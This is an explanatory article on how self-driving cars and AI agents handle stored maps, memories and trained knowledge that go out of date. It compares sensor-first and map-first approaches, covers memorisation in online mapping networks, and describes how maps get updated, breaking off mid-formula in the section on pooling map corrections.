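# Outdated world models in AI systems that act in a changing physical environment

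## What it means for a map or memory to be out of date

Self-driving cars, robots and AI agents often act on a stored picture of the world as well as on current sensor data. The stored picture may be a map, notes from earlier visits, or facts a model learned in training. Because the world changes after the picture is recorded, the picture and the sensor data eventually conflict. Designers have to decide which of the two the system should act on.

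Suppose a self-driving car is in the right lane of a city street with two lanes in its direction. Its map shows the lane open as far as the next junction, but a crew has coned it off for the day. If the planning software treats the map as fixed, the car stays in a lane where people are working. If the software treats the cameras as final, the car correctly moves over, but it will also move over when the cameras mistake a harmless object for a cone. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, describe how a map can confine a vehicle to a set of legal "rails" and warn that software which treats the map as a hard constraint may make confident but wrong assumptions about the street.

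### Three kinds of stored picture

A *prior map* is a map the system carries that was made before the current trip. In automated driving this is usually an *HD map* (high-definition map), which records the positions of lanes, crossings and signs to within centimetres or decimetres. In *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say the industry usually requires accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres, but they know of no official international document that sets this requirement.

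*Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) describes four steps in making an HD map: survey vehicles record the streets with laser scanners (lidar), panoramic cameras and precise satellite positioning; software turns the recordings into a draft; a partly automated process corrects the draft; and the company validates the result before release. If a street changes after the survey, a car's map will not show the change until new data reach the map maker and a new version reaches the car. Wijaya and colleagues point out that survey fleets are expensive and therefore small; ordinary cars could supply data much more often, but with less reliable sensors. *Online Map Validation for Autonomous Driving* (Knoll, 2019) treats the map as another sensor, one whose view traffic cannot block but whose data arrive after an unknown and possibly long delay. Engineers accept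 the delay because the map covers places the real sensors cannot reach. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climb that hides a sharp bend from the cameras, where a car with a good map can slow down early.

An AI agent, meaning a program that chooses and carries out one action after another, may instead keep its own memory. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a small, controlled version of this using FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. Before anything changes, 20 random walks over the 8-by-8 grid record what is in the cells they reach, and the experimenters' software fills in the rest. This produces 64 notes, one per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The notes then stay fixed while some of the ice turns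 into holes and some of the holes freeze over. Outside the laboratory, an agent could correct its notes, but only if it revisits the place and recognises that what it finds there bears on an old note.

The remaining kind of stored picture is in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, learns many facts during training about which roads, bridges and buildings exist. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. In ordinary use the weights do not change after training, so to give the model newer facts, the developer must retrain it, edit the weights, or supply the facts with each question. The age of a fact in the weights is harder to check because the fact has no date attached, whereas an HD map has a release date and a note can carry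 a timestamp.

### Staleness, and the faults that resemble it

A stored claim is *stale* if it was true when recorded and is false now because the world has changed. Sun and Zhang can write this as a formula, since in their game every note was correct at the start:

$$y_i(t) = \mathbb{I}\left[h(c_i^0) \neq h(g_t[p_i])\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the cell that note $i$ describes, $c_i^0$ is the recorded cell type, and $g_t[p_i]$ is the type actually there at time $t$. The function $h$ equals 1 for a hole and 0 for anything else. The note is stale when $y_i(t)$ equals 1. So a SAFE note is stale exactly when its cell is now a hole, and a DANGER note is stale exactly when its cell is now ice.

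Real roads need a looser test, because no two surveys of an unchanged street agree perfectly. Pauls (2024), in *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, imagines a trained person redrawing the map from current sensor data with a clear view. A stored element is outdated if the new map would contain nothing similar to it, allowing for the usual variation between annotators. This test excludes many changes that do not matter, such as replacing a traffic sign with one of the same kind in the same spot.

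The test is too generous because it also counts elements that were never right, such as a surveyor's mistake, as outdated. It is also too strict because Pauls deliberately leaves out new elements. If the city puts up a stop sign where none stood before, nothing already on the map becomes outdated. This is awkward for navigation, since a car may treat the absence of a stop sign on its map as a claim that it need not stop. *NavMapFusion* (2025), a system that builds a local map from its sensors and an ordinary navigation map, could rely on the navigation map so heavily that it left out parts of the road its sensors had picked up. A gap in a map can mislead a machine as much as a false entry can, so it makes sense to count the gap as a claim that nothing is there.

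A claim can also go out of date without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that remember their users. A user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later reports a broken leg. The user hasn't said that the commute changed, but the old note is no longer reliable for planning this week's travel. Similarly, a stored travel time goes out of date when a bridge on the route closes, even if the report of the closure doesn't mention travel times.

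Old records can still be useful. *PACMI* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories, keeps stale memories as history, since they may still be correct about the past. For example, "The lane was open on 3 March" remains true even if the lane later closes. A map can also be only partly out of date. *Mind the map! Accounting for existing map information when estimating online HDMaps* (2023) discusses maps that are outdated because crossings have moved or the city has rebuilt junctions, and notes that much of such a map remains correct. Pauls argues for checking maps element by element because the more detail a map holds, the more likely it is that something in it has changed.

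A map can also fail to match the street for other reasons. *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving* (Kuhn, 2023) lists five causes of a mismatch: real-world change, interrupted map updates, map inaccuracy, other data errors, and localisation errors. An industry panel had discussed the same five in *Panel discussion* (2022), from the NDS Association, which works on map standards. Only real-world change makes a true claim out of date. An interrupted update leaves the outdated claim in the car after the map maker has corrected it, so the remedy is a better connection rather than another survey.

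A map that was wrong from the start may join two lanes that never met. Software can sometimes catch such an error without any new data from the road. He et al., for example, check maps for inconsistencies in geometry, connections and elevation. The same checks would do little to detect an outdated map, because last year's map of a street that the city has since rebuilt is usually still consistent with itself, even though it no longer matches the street.

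In a *localisation error*, the map is right but the car has misjudged its own position, so every lane and crossing appears displaced. If the car's estimate of its heading is off by just one degree, a point 50 metres ahead appears shifted sideways by almost 90 centimetres. For this reason, *D2HDMap* (2026), which predicts local maps from sensor data and an existing map, trains its model with rotated as well as shifted positions. Localisation errors are hard to distinguish from errors in the map. Pauls calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a car needs to know where it is to check the map and needs an accurate map to work out where it is.

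*Sensor error* is a fault in the observation rather than the map. A truck parked over a crossing hides it from the camera, so the crossing looks as if it has been removed. Lambert and Hays use lidar to tell the two cases apart. If the laser hits something nearer than where the crossing should be, their software leaves that crossing out of the comparison.

*Distribution shift* means that a model receives inputs unlike its training data, such as snow-covered streets for a network trained in a warm city. Perception gets worse, though every entry on the map may still be true. Conversely, when a street is repainted with a new lane layout, the map is wrong about every lane, but a perception model may handle the street without trouble because it looks like any other.

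A map entry can be current for one use and out of date for another. Suppose the stripes of a pedestrian crossing have worn away until a camera barely picks them up. Lambert and Hays do not count fading as a change, because it does not alter the layout of the road, and they want a detector to ignore it along with season and lighting. This is sensible for a car deciding whether to give way, since the entry tells it where people cross, and they still cross there. But cars also use road markings to work out their own position, and Wijaya and colleagues warn that fading lane lines can spoil the match with the map and may even lead to accidents. For that purpose, the entry records visible paint at a certain spot, which is no longer accurate. Pauls's imaginary annotator provides a workable but imprecise threshold, by which the crossing is outdated once nobody would draw it any more.

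Testing whether a claim is out of date requires first settling what period it covers. Suppose a road closes every night, and a survey vehicle that passed at noon recorded it as open. If the entry means "open at all hours", it was wrong from the start. If it means "open now", it goes out of date every evening and becomes true again every morning. Neither reading helps a car that arrives at midnight. Storing the timetable solves the problem, because "closed from 22:00 to 5:00" stays true until the authorities change the hours.

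### When the two sources conflict

To decide whether to enter a place, it is enough to label it "safe" or "dangerous" according to each of the two sources, which gives four cases. A *missed hazard* means acting as if a place were safe when it is dangerous. A *false hazard* means acting as if a place were dangerous or closed when it is safe and open.

| Stored picture | Current perception | If the stored picture is right | If perception is right |
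|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | No conflict | No conflict |
| Safe | Dangerous | Acting on perception is a false hazard | Acting on the stored picture is a missed hazard |
| Dangerous | Safe | Acting on perception is a missed hazard | Acting on the stored picture is a false hazard |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | No conflict | No conflict |

The coned-off lane belongs in the second row, with perception right. The same row covers a car whose camera mistakes steam for a solid obstacle on an open road, where the map is right. In the third row, a map may still show a closure that the city lifted last week. Or it may correctly show a deep dip under a railway bridge that has filled with water, while the cameras detect only a smooth wet surface. A rule that always favours one source will therefore produce both kinds of error, and which kind is more common depends on how the stored picture and the sensors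 tend to fail. The two sources can also agree about a place and both be wrong.

In Sun and Zhang's game, the current grid is always correct and fully visible, though a model may misread it, so whenever a note really conflicts with the grid, the note is wrong. A testbed like this is good for isolating the harm that stale notes do, but it cannot show how far to trust an unreliable sensor, such as a camera in the rain.

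Engineers often handle changes separately according to how long they last. They distinguish a *permanent change*, such as repainted lanes, from a *temporary change*, such as a coned-off lane or a flood. Wijaya and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts map information by how quickly it changes: other road users in seconds, fallen trees in minutes, road works and lane closures in hours, and lanes, signals and traffic rules in days or longer. A traditional map covers only the last group.

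Lambert and Hays propose leaving cones, barriers and temporary closures to the vehicle's own object recognition, and using map-change detection for lasting changes to lanes and crossings. They did not test this postulate, but there are decent reasons for it. Temporary changes are far more common in cities than permanent ones. Cones and barriers are compact objects of the kind detectors already learn to recognise, whereas a lane layout covers a long stretch of road and other vehicles may hide much of it. Also, if a map maker needs a week to publish a one-day closure, the update reaches the car after the cones have gone and creates a false hazard.

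The division between permanent features, which the map records, and temporary ones, which the car must sense, has exceptions in both directions. Pauls regards road works in progress as the easy case, because warning signs and coloured markings make them conspicuous. The hard case is work that a crew finished overnight, because the change is permanent but not yet on the map, the warning signs have gone, and the first car to arrive has only its own sensors to go on. Pauls would also have the map include road works and accidents, though they are temporary, once another vehicle has driven past them. Whether that is realistic depends on how quickly a fleet can share what it finds.

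### Four views on which source should prevail

There are four main positions on what a vehicle should do when its map and sensors disagree. The first is that it should trust its sensors, because only they show the world as it is now. The second is that it should rely on the map, and its operator should keep the map up to date, because a good map extends beyond the range of any sensor and is unaffected by bad weather. The third is a compromise in which the vehicle weighs the map and sensors by how reliable each is at that place and time. The fourth and most cautious is that it should act on whichever source indicates danger and accept some needless stops and detours.

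Much of the disagreement depends on matters of fact. Relying on the map looks far better if roads seldom change and corrections arrive within hours than if a car may go months without an update. Letting sensors override the map is a poor choice if they fail mostly in places the map covers well. Weighing the map against the sensors requires an estimate of the map's reliability that stays accurate on a street that has just changed, so it matters whether a vehicle can detect from its own data that its map is out of date. It also matters whether agents act correctly after detecting a conflict, and whether language models can estimate how old their information is. The case for the cautious rule depends on how often false hazards occur and how much harm they cause, since a car that stops for no reason in fast traffic is itself a danger.

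## The case for letting current perception overrule the map

Tesla is the best-known opponent of driving with HD maps. The journalist Fred Lambert (2026) recounts in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that its chief executive, Elon Musk, spent years arguing that self-driving systems which rely on maps are brittle. The argument goes roughly like this. Only sensors measure the street as it is now. Keeping a centimetre-accurate map of every road up to date costs too much, so parts of it will always be outdated. A car that cannot drive without its map will fail wherever the map is wrong or missing. Every self-driving car needs good perception anyway, since no map shows pedestrians or other traffic. Engineers should therefore make perception good enough to drive on, and have the car rely on it whenever it conflicts with a map.

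Researchers in online mapping, where the car builds a local map from its own sensors as it drives, give similar reasons. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a pre-built map is useful only with precise localisation and continuous updates, whereas an online map does not rely on the street staying the same since a survey. *SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) adds that HD maps are too expensive to label and maintain at scale.

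The conclusion is that current perception should take priority over the map, so "mapless" is a slightly misleading name for it. A car can still carry a map and rely on its cameras when the two disagree.

### Tesla turns to maps of its own

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, a shareholder complained that the company's driving software, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), had trouble with speed limits, parking and route choice, and asked why Tesla relied on other companies' maps. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, agreed that "we shouldn't be depending on external people's maps" and said that Tesla was building its own. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *特斯拉确认正自研AI地图，将随FSD v15逐步推送* that Google currently supplies the street data, satellite images and traffic information, while Tesla computes the routes. For the new map, customers' cars will collect data on driving speeds, stop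 signs, traffic lights and car parks. Tesla could later add potholes and concealed exits. The next major version of FSD will initially use the map at the start and end of trips.

Fred Lambert considers this a reversal. He thinks Tesla's fleet now does the same job as the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company that maps its roads in detail, and he dismisses the reply that Tesla's maps are coarser and serve other purposes. That reply is stronger than he allows. If the map shows a speed limit of 50 but a new sign shows 30, and the car obeys the sign, Musk's principle still holds. The shareholder's complaint may even support that principle, since Elluswamy blamed the trouble on outside maps rather than on the cameras.

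The claim about cost is weaker, because keeping a map current may not be so expensive if customers' cars can refresh it during ordinary driving. As early as 2015, Tesla told *Fortune* that it was using customers' cars to build maps with "100 times the level of granularity" of ordinary navigation maps.

Tesla's record shows that cars can drive commercially without an HD map. 苏 (2026) reported for Tencent, in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, that by the end of September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver and the supervised version of FSD had 1.74 million subscribers. But distance alone doesn't establish how safe the cars are, and they had Google's map data for navigation.

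An open-source project has moved in the same direction as Tesla. The Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group started *AutoE2E* (2026), a compact driving model, with cameras only, then added an HD map and a planned route. The group reasons that real vehicles often have this information, so a camera-only test leaves out something the model was built to use. The group does not credit the route with improving the model's accuracy, because the software reconstructed each route from the path the human driver later took, which reveals part of the answer.

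### From camera images to lane lines

MapTR, which Bencheng Liao and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for most later online mapping. Mazumder and Flohr's SatMap keeps MapTR's main steps.

The car first takes one picture from each of its cameras, of which there are six in the usual dataset. A neural network turns each picture into a coarse grid of *features*, which are lists of numbers that encode what each patch of the picture contains, such as paint, kerb or tarmac.

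These features are still arranged as they appear in the camera images, but the planner needs them arranged as on a map. Converting them is difficult because a pixel gives a direction but not a distance. The software therefore lays an empty grid over the ground around the car, as if viewed from above (a *bird's-eye view*). SatMap's grid has 80 by 40 cells, each 0.75 metres wide, and covers 60 by 30 metres. Because each camera's position and optics are known, the software can calculate where each cell would appear in the images and gather the features found there. AutoE2E uses a larger grid of 300 by 200 cells, each 0.6 metres wide, and checks four heights at each cell because roads are rarely perfectly flat.

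The network next uses *queries*, which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query is a slot for one map element. The network fills each slot using the relevant parts of the bird's-eye grid, then outputs the element's type (lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing) and a series of points. The points join into a line the planner can use directly, with no need to trace lines through a coloured image afterwards. MapTR uses queries at two levels, for whole elements and for the points within them.

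The predicted lines come in no particular order, so during training the software matches them one-to-one with the true lines in the way that gives the smallest total error. MapTR also treats any equivalent order of a line's points as correct, since a lane divider is the same whether its points are listed from north to south or south to north.

Researchers usually score the result by *mean average precision* (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100:

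$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau\in T}\mathrm{AP}_\tau, \qquad T=\{0.5,\ 1.0,\ 1.5\}\ \text{metres}$$

Here $\mathrm{AP}_\tau$ is higher when a model finds more of the true lines and predicts fewer false ones. A predicted line counts as correct only if its average distance from the true line (the *Chamfer distance*) is below $\tau$. The final score is the average over element types.

On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, MapTR scores 50.3. HIMap, the best camera-only model in Mazumder and Flohr's 2026 comparison, scores 66.7. SatMap scores 67.8, or 72.7 with longer training, but it also uses a satellite image, which can be out of date. Models that take an old map as input are covered in the case for weighing the two sources. All of these scores are inflated, for reasons explained below.

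A good online map does not guarantee good driving, because the planner may hardly use it. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) argue in *MAP* that most driving models treat mapping as a training task and then neglect the resulting map. They fed the map features directly into the planner, together with the car's speed and heading. In a public competition, their system's average path error was 2.56 metres, against 3.07 for the baseline, and it left the road in 0.39% of cases instead of 0.89%, but its collision rate was higher, at 0.96% against 0.71%. This makes sense if the map mainly helps a car stay on the road rather than avoid other traffic.

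### What the sensors miss

Sensors detect only what is in view, and a row of parked cars can hide a kerb for a whole block. The usual remedy is to combine current sensor data with earlier data, recorded before the view was blocked. Mazumder and Flohr accept that this helps with moving vehicles but say it cannot deal with obstructions that don't move, such as parked cars. Advocates of mapless driving can still answer that a car can slow down when its view is blocked, as a careful human does, though the trip will take somewhat longer.

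Distance is a more stubborn problem. Suppose a camera sits at height $h$ above a flat road. A spot on the road at distance $d$ appears at an angle of about $h/d$ below the horizon, so a small error $\Delta\theta$ in that angle produces a distance error of about

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2}{h}\,\Delta\theta$$

With the camera 1.5 metres up, an error of a tenth of a degree misplaces a point 15 metres away by about 26 centimetres and a point 60 metres away by more than 4 metres. A lane divider that runs straight ahead is barely affected, because the error mostly moves its points along the line, but a crossing that lies across the road ends up in the wrong place.

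Published scores also fall with distance. Mazumder and Flohr report that MapTR, after long training, scores 58.7 on an area reaching 30 metres ahead and behind, but 39.1 when the area reaches 60 metres. The larger area includes the easy ground near the car, so accuracy at the far end must be lower still. How much this matters depends on speed. With a one-second reaction and firm braking on a dry road, a car doing 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so a 30-metre map is just about enough. At 120 km/h, the car needs well over 100 metres.

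Weather and faults reduce accuracy further. MapTR's score falls from 62.1 in sunshine to 52.8 in rain. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 online mapping models and variants on nuScenes recordings artificially corrupted with snow, fog, darkness, motion blur, dropped frames and dead cameras. The camera-only models kept between about 40% and 57% of their normal scores, averaged over the kinds of corruption and three levels of severity. Snow lowered scores the most because it covers the road markings.

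Adding lidar does not solve the problem on its own. The version of HIMap that combines cameras and lidar scored 74.3 on clean data but kept only 42% of that score when one or both sensors failed. Hao and colleagues attribute this to designs that assume complete data from both sensors. Models that used lidar alone lost more than 80% of their accuracy in simulated snow, and about as much when the data came from a different lidar configuration. Using earlier frames did help, raising the share of its accuracy that a camera model kept from 47% to 56% in one comparison.

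These results are less damaging to the mapless position than they look, because a car with a map also needs working sensors to find its position on the map and avoid other road users. If snow blinds every camera, a perfect map will not reveal the cyclist ahead. The map can still give the position of the road edge so that the car can pull over, provided the car knows where it is. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Fred Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's statement that pets, which are hard to make out in the dark, restrict the service at night. This limit is a reason to add lidar or radar rather than a map, because no map shows where a pet will be.

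### An old map inside the network

A car without a stored map can still rely on outdated road layouts if its online mapping model memorised them during training. These models learn from recordings paired with HD maps, which serve as the correct answers. If the training drives pass one junction many times, a network can reduce its errors either by learning to work out a road layout from what is in view, or by learning to recognise that junction by its buildings and signs and output the layout that went with it. Only the first skill carries over to a new street, or to the same street after the city rebuilds it.

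Lilja and colleagues found that the standard tests cannot distinguish between these. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2, a larger American dataset. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) explains that the makers of both datasets divided the recordings by time rather than place because they designed them mainly for detecting objects and predicting how they move. Parked vehicles change from one drive to the next, but junctions stay the same, so a mapping model can be tested on junctions it saw in training.

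Lilja and colleagues then redrew the divisions so that the training and test areas no longer overlapped, and retrained the models. The score of MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes, which covers about 5 square kilometres. On Argoverse 2, which covers about 17, it fell only from 65.3 to 55.2. Across all the models that output lines, scores fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. When the test streets were in different cities from the training streets, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

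Two other findings make it unlikely that harder test streets are the whole explanation. When the researchers gave MapTRv2 four times as many training frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on the separated one. The extra frames therefore improved almost nothing except recall of the streets they showed. In one scene, MapTR also drew a side road that appeared in none of its input images and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses images from a single moment, so it could not have picked these up a few seconds earlier.

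Newer work, including *D2HDMap* and *MapLightning* (2026), has started to use separated data, though *MapLightning* found a 2.1% overlap in the split *D2HDMap* uses. Scores on separated data remain low. When Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, retrained SparseDrive, a model that maps and plans together, on such data, its mapping score on nuScenes dropped from 55.1 to 22.3 and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

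It is less clear how much recall contributes to driving in general. Poh and colleagues studied NAVSIM, a widely used test in which a model plans the next four seconds of a recorded drive. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable. Nearly 90% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each model twice, once using the original division between training and test scenes and once using a division that separated them geographically. They then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

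| Model | Input | Original training | Separated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP | the car's own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The advantage of the original training came almost entirely from places that a training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the loss came from outright failures. Without training drives at the test places, DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. A developer cannot remove the hidden map just by leaving HD maps out of training. DrivoR never had a mapping task, and the gap persisted when the researchers removed that task from the other two camera-based models.

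In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had instead concluded that memorised places were unlikely to be the main explanation of DrivoR's performance. They removed all the Pittsburgh drives from its training and tested it in Pittsburgh, on the second version of NAVSIM, and its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. But that version also tests models on computer-generated views from positions beside the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on real recordings with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. In their main experiment, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places that training drives had passed. So the results probably differ more because of the tests than because of the models. Perhaps networks recognise a place less readily in generated images, but nobody has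 shown this. Löwens and colleagues are right that recall is not the main source of the scores, since the models in the table keep over 90% of their scores without it.

Their main experiment better supports the case for perception. They took away DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. On the first version of NAVSIM, it scored 91.1 with the stored features, 93.7 with cameras, and 72.9 with neither. The stored features were almost enough because little in the four seconds tested required a reaction to other traffic. They then tried 21 simulated scenes with extra road users added. There the model scored 53.8 with cameras, 39.2 with neither cameras nor stored features, and 28.1 with stored features alone. With so few scenes, the exact scores mean little, but relying on stored features appears to have been worse than having no visual information.

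If a city rebuilds a junction after the training drives, a mapless car may output the old lanes even with its cameras pointed at the new ones. Poh and colleagues found a hint of this in one scene. Models that had not trained there marked an area as drivable based on the camera images. Models that had trained there left it out, as the official map did, and scored better because their output matched the map. On a rebuilt street, recalling the old layout would be the failure that mapless driving is supposed to prevent. It would also be harder to repair than an outdated map, because a map maker can correct a single lane, but a developer has no list of the streets held in a network's weights.

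More varied training data should make recall less useful, as the smaller losses on Argoverse 2 suggest. A fleet as large as Tesla's supplies that variety, but it also passes the same busy junctions thousands of times, and it is not obvious which effect is stronger. The experiments so far compare familiar places with unfamiliar ones. A more direct test would use streets rebuilt after the training drives and check whether the network draws the new lanes or the old ones.

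## The case for relying on a map that is kept up to date

Waymo maps every area before its robotaxis begin service there. According to Waymo, the maps record lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crossings in detail, and each car matches them with live sensor data to find its exact position. By March 2026 the company was providing nearly 500,000 rides a week in ten cities, according to the podcast Cheeky Pint. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, also relies on maps but builds them from data that its customers' cars collect. Cameras on those cars detect lane markings, signs and other landmarks, and the cars upload compact descriptions of them instead of video.

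The argument for relying on a map is that most of a street stays the same from one day to the next. A survey vehicle can record the lasting features carefully, people can check the record, and every car in the fleet can then use it in any weather. Few enough streets change that the cars can detect and report the changes themselves. The map will sometimes be wrong, but less often than the cameras if corrections arrive quickly.

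Waymo's cars can still depart from the map when their sensors contradict it. Waymo (2020) explains that a car adjusts in real time when it encounters a closure or construction zone missing from the map, and Waymo's help pages warn passengers that a car may change its route if it senses a blockage. This adjustment can fail. In May 2026 seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, according to the recall filing in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). The dispute with the mapless camp is therefore mostly about whether a car should, by default, take the lasting features of a street from a map.

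### What a map adds to the sensors

The most obvious advantage of an HD map is its range. Wijaya and colleagues say it gives reliable information about fixed features more than 200 metres away, even around corners. The larger online maps in the previous section's tests extended only 60 metres ahead, and their accuracy was already falling at that distance.

Some facts are hard to get from sensors at any distance. In its 2020 account, Waymo gives the example of a robotaxi approaching a junction where only the side street has a stop sign. The sign faces the side street, so the robotaxi's cameras will at best pick up the back of it. Because the map shows that vehicles on the side street have to stop, the robotaxi can treat one that is going too fast to stop as a danger and react early. Without the map, the software would have the other vehicle's speed but no way of telling that it was abnormal.

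A map can also record where local traffic laws apply. San Francisco has marked Safety Zones where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. If a bus has stopped near one, a car may not pass it at more than 10 mph (16 km/h) unless signs say otherwise. A network trained mainly in other cities would be unlikely to slow down, so Waymo writes the zones into its map. Waymo also records which openings along a street are real driveways, since many shops have roller shutters and lowered kerbs that look just like driveways. A map is less useful for the reversible lanes on the Golden Gate Bridge. It can record that a lane changes direction, but the car still needs the current direction.

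People can inspect a map before any car uses it. Waymo tests and verifies each new map before releasing it to the fleet, which nobody can do for the street layouts a network memorised in training. Explicit road data also allow checks on the car's decisions. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Cheeky Pint that the company adds structured information, such as roads, signs and speed limits, to what its networks learn, partly to allow extra safety checks while the car is driving. Some of this information can come from the car reading signs itself, but a map is a convenient source, and simple software can test a planned path against it.

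A correction to a shared map reaches every car, so the whole fleet benefits from one car's discovery. However, a wrong entry also reaches every car. If the map omits a new stop sign, each car that relies on it will make the same mistake at the same junction until someone corrects the map. Camera errors depend more on light, traffic and viewing angle, so they are less likely to affect every car in the same place, although cars that run the same network share its weaknesses.

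### How often streets change

The strength of this case depends on how quickly a map goes out of date. The best public figures are old. They come from a 2021 study by Lambert and Hays, which used five months of data from a self-driving fleet in six American cities. They divided each city into square tiles, 30 metres on a side, and calculated the chance that the lane layout or a pedestrian crossing had changed during the five months, counting only tiles that the fleet had visited at least five times.

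For a route through $n$ tiles, each with a chance $p$ of changing, the chance of at least one change is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

if the tiles change independently. A route of 10 km passes through about 333 tiles. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a map that nobody has updated for five months.

| City | Chance that a tile changes in five months | Expected number of changed tiles on 10 km | Chance of at least one |
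|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0.0068 | 2.3 | 90% |
| Detroit | 0.0056 | 1.9 | 85% |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.0046 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Miami | 0.0038 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Austin | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Palo Alto | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 21% |

A five-month-old map of Pittsburgh is almost certain to be wrong somewhere on a crosstown trip, while one of Palo Alto probably isn't. Cities in the same country can differ tenfold, so a single refresh schedule for all of them would make little sense.

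The percentages in the last column are probably too high, because tiles do not change independently. When a crew repaints a street, it changes several neighbouring tiles at once. If changes in Pittsburgh typically came in runs of four tiles, the expected number of changed tiles on the route would still be 2.3, but the chance of encountering at least one would fall from 90% to about 43%, because the changes would be concentrated in fewer trips.

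However, the rates cover only lane geometry and crossings on ordinary city streets. They exclude highways, new speed limits, replaced signs and, most importantly, temporary changes such as lane closures, which far outnumber permanent ones. A car that treats its map as complete will therefore encounter errors in it considerably more often than the table indicates.

The study also gives the chance that a tile the car is driving through has changed as about 5.5 in 100,000, or one changed tile every 540 km or so. With a Pittsburgh map not updated for five months, a car would encounter a changed tile about every 4.4 km. One would expect this gap if the fleet's operator had been correcting its map all along, though differences in where the cars drove may also contribute.

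At a rate of one changed tile per 540 km, a private motorist might encounter two or three a month, but a fleet encounters them routinely. If Waymo's rides average 8 km and the old rate still holds, its passengers pass through more than 7,000 changed tiles a week. Lambert and Hays estimate that American drivers as a whole could have billions of such encounters a year. A car could make a mistake in any of these encounters, but it could also report the change.

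Map companies report higher rates of change, but they measure something else. *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) cites a figure from the map maker TomTom that 15% of roads change in some way each year. The Pittsburgh rate is 1.6% of tiles a year, and a road is longer than a tile. At that rate, a road ten tiles long would have about a 15% chance of at least one change in a year, although the close match is partly luck, since TomTom counts changes of every kind. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that yearly updates by AutoNavi, Alibaba's map service in China, cover about 10% of the national road network. That is the share the company revised, so it may include corrections of old mistakes and cannot include changes that nobody noticed.

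### From a mismatch to a corrected map

Since survey fleets are too small to catch these changes quickly, most operators rely on ordinary vehicles or robotaxis to detect them, and update only the affected parts of the map. When a vehicle flags a mismatch, the operator pools reports from several vehicles, has software or a person confirm the change, and sends out the new version.

*LDMapNet-U* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the first stage at Baidu, which runs another large Chinese map service. Software on Baidu's self-driving vehicles roughly compares what the sensors detect with the map. The company collects road images and assembles them into a view from above only where that comparison suggests a change. Baidu therefore has far less data to collect, but a change that the rough check misses never reaches the better software that runs after it.

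*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the car itself check the map for changes. Its network uses the camera images and the existing map to sort road elements into three groups: those that match the map, those on the map that no longer exist, and those that are new. The car uses only the first group to work out its position, since a lane line that has moved would otherwise throw off the estimate. In the paper's tests, this reduced the average sideways error from 16 to 12.5 centimetres.

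Pooling comes next, because one drive is weak evidence. For narrow roads Baidu accepts images from a single trip, but for roads with more than three lanes it combines several, presumably because other traffic hides more of a wide road. RTMap's cloud software pools positions by giving more weight to the more certain ones. In one dimension, the new position $m$ of a point on the map is

$$m = \frac{w_0 m_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j}{w_0 + \sum_j w_j}$$

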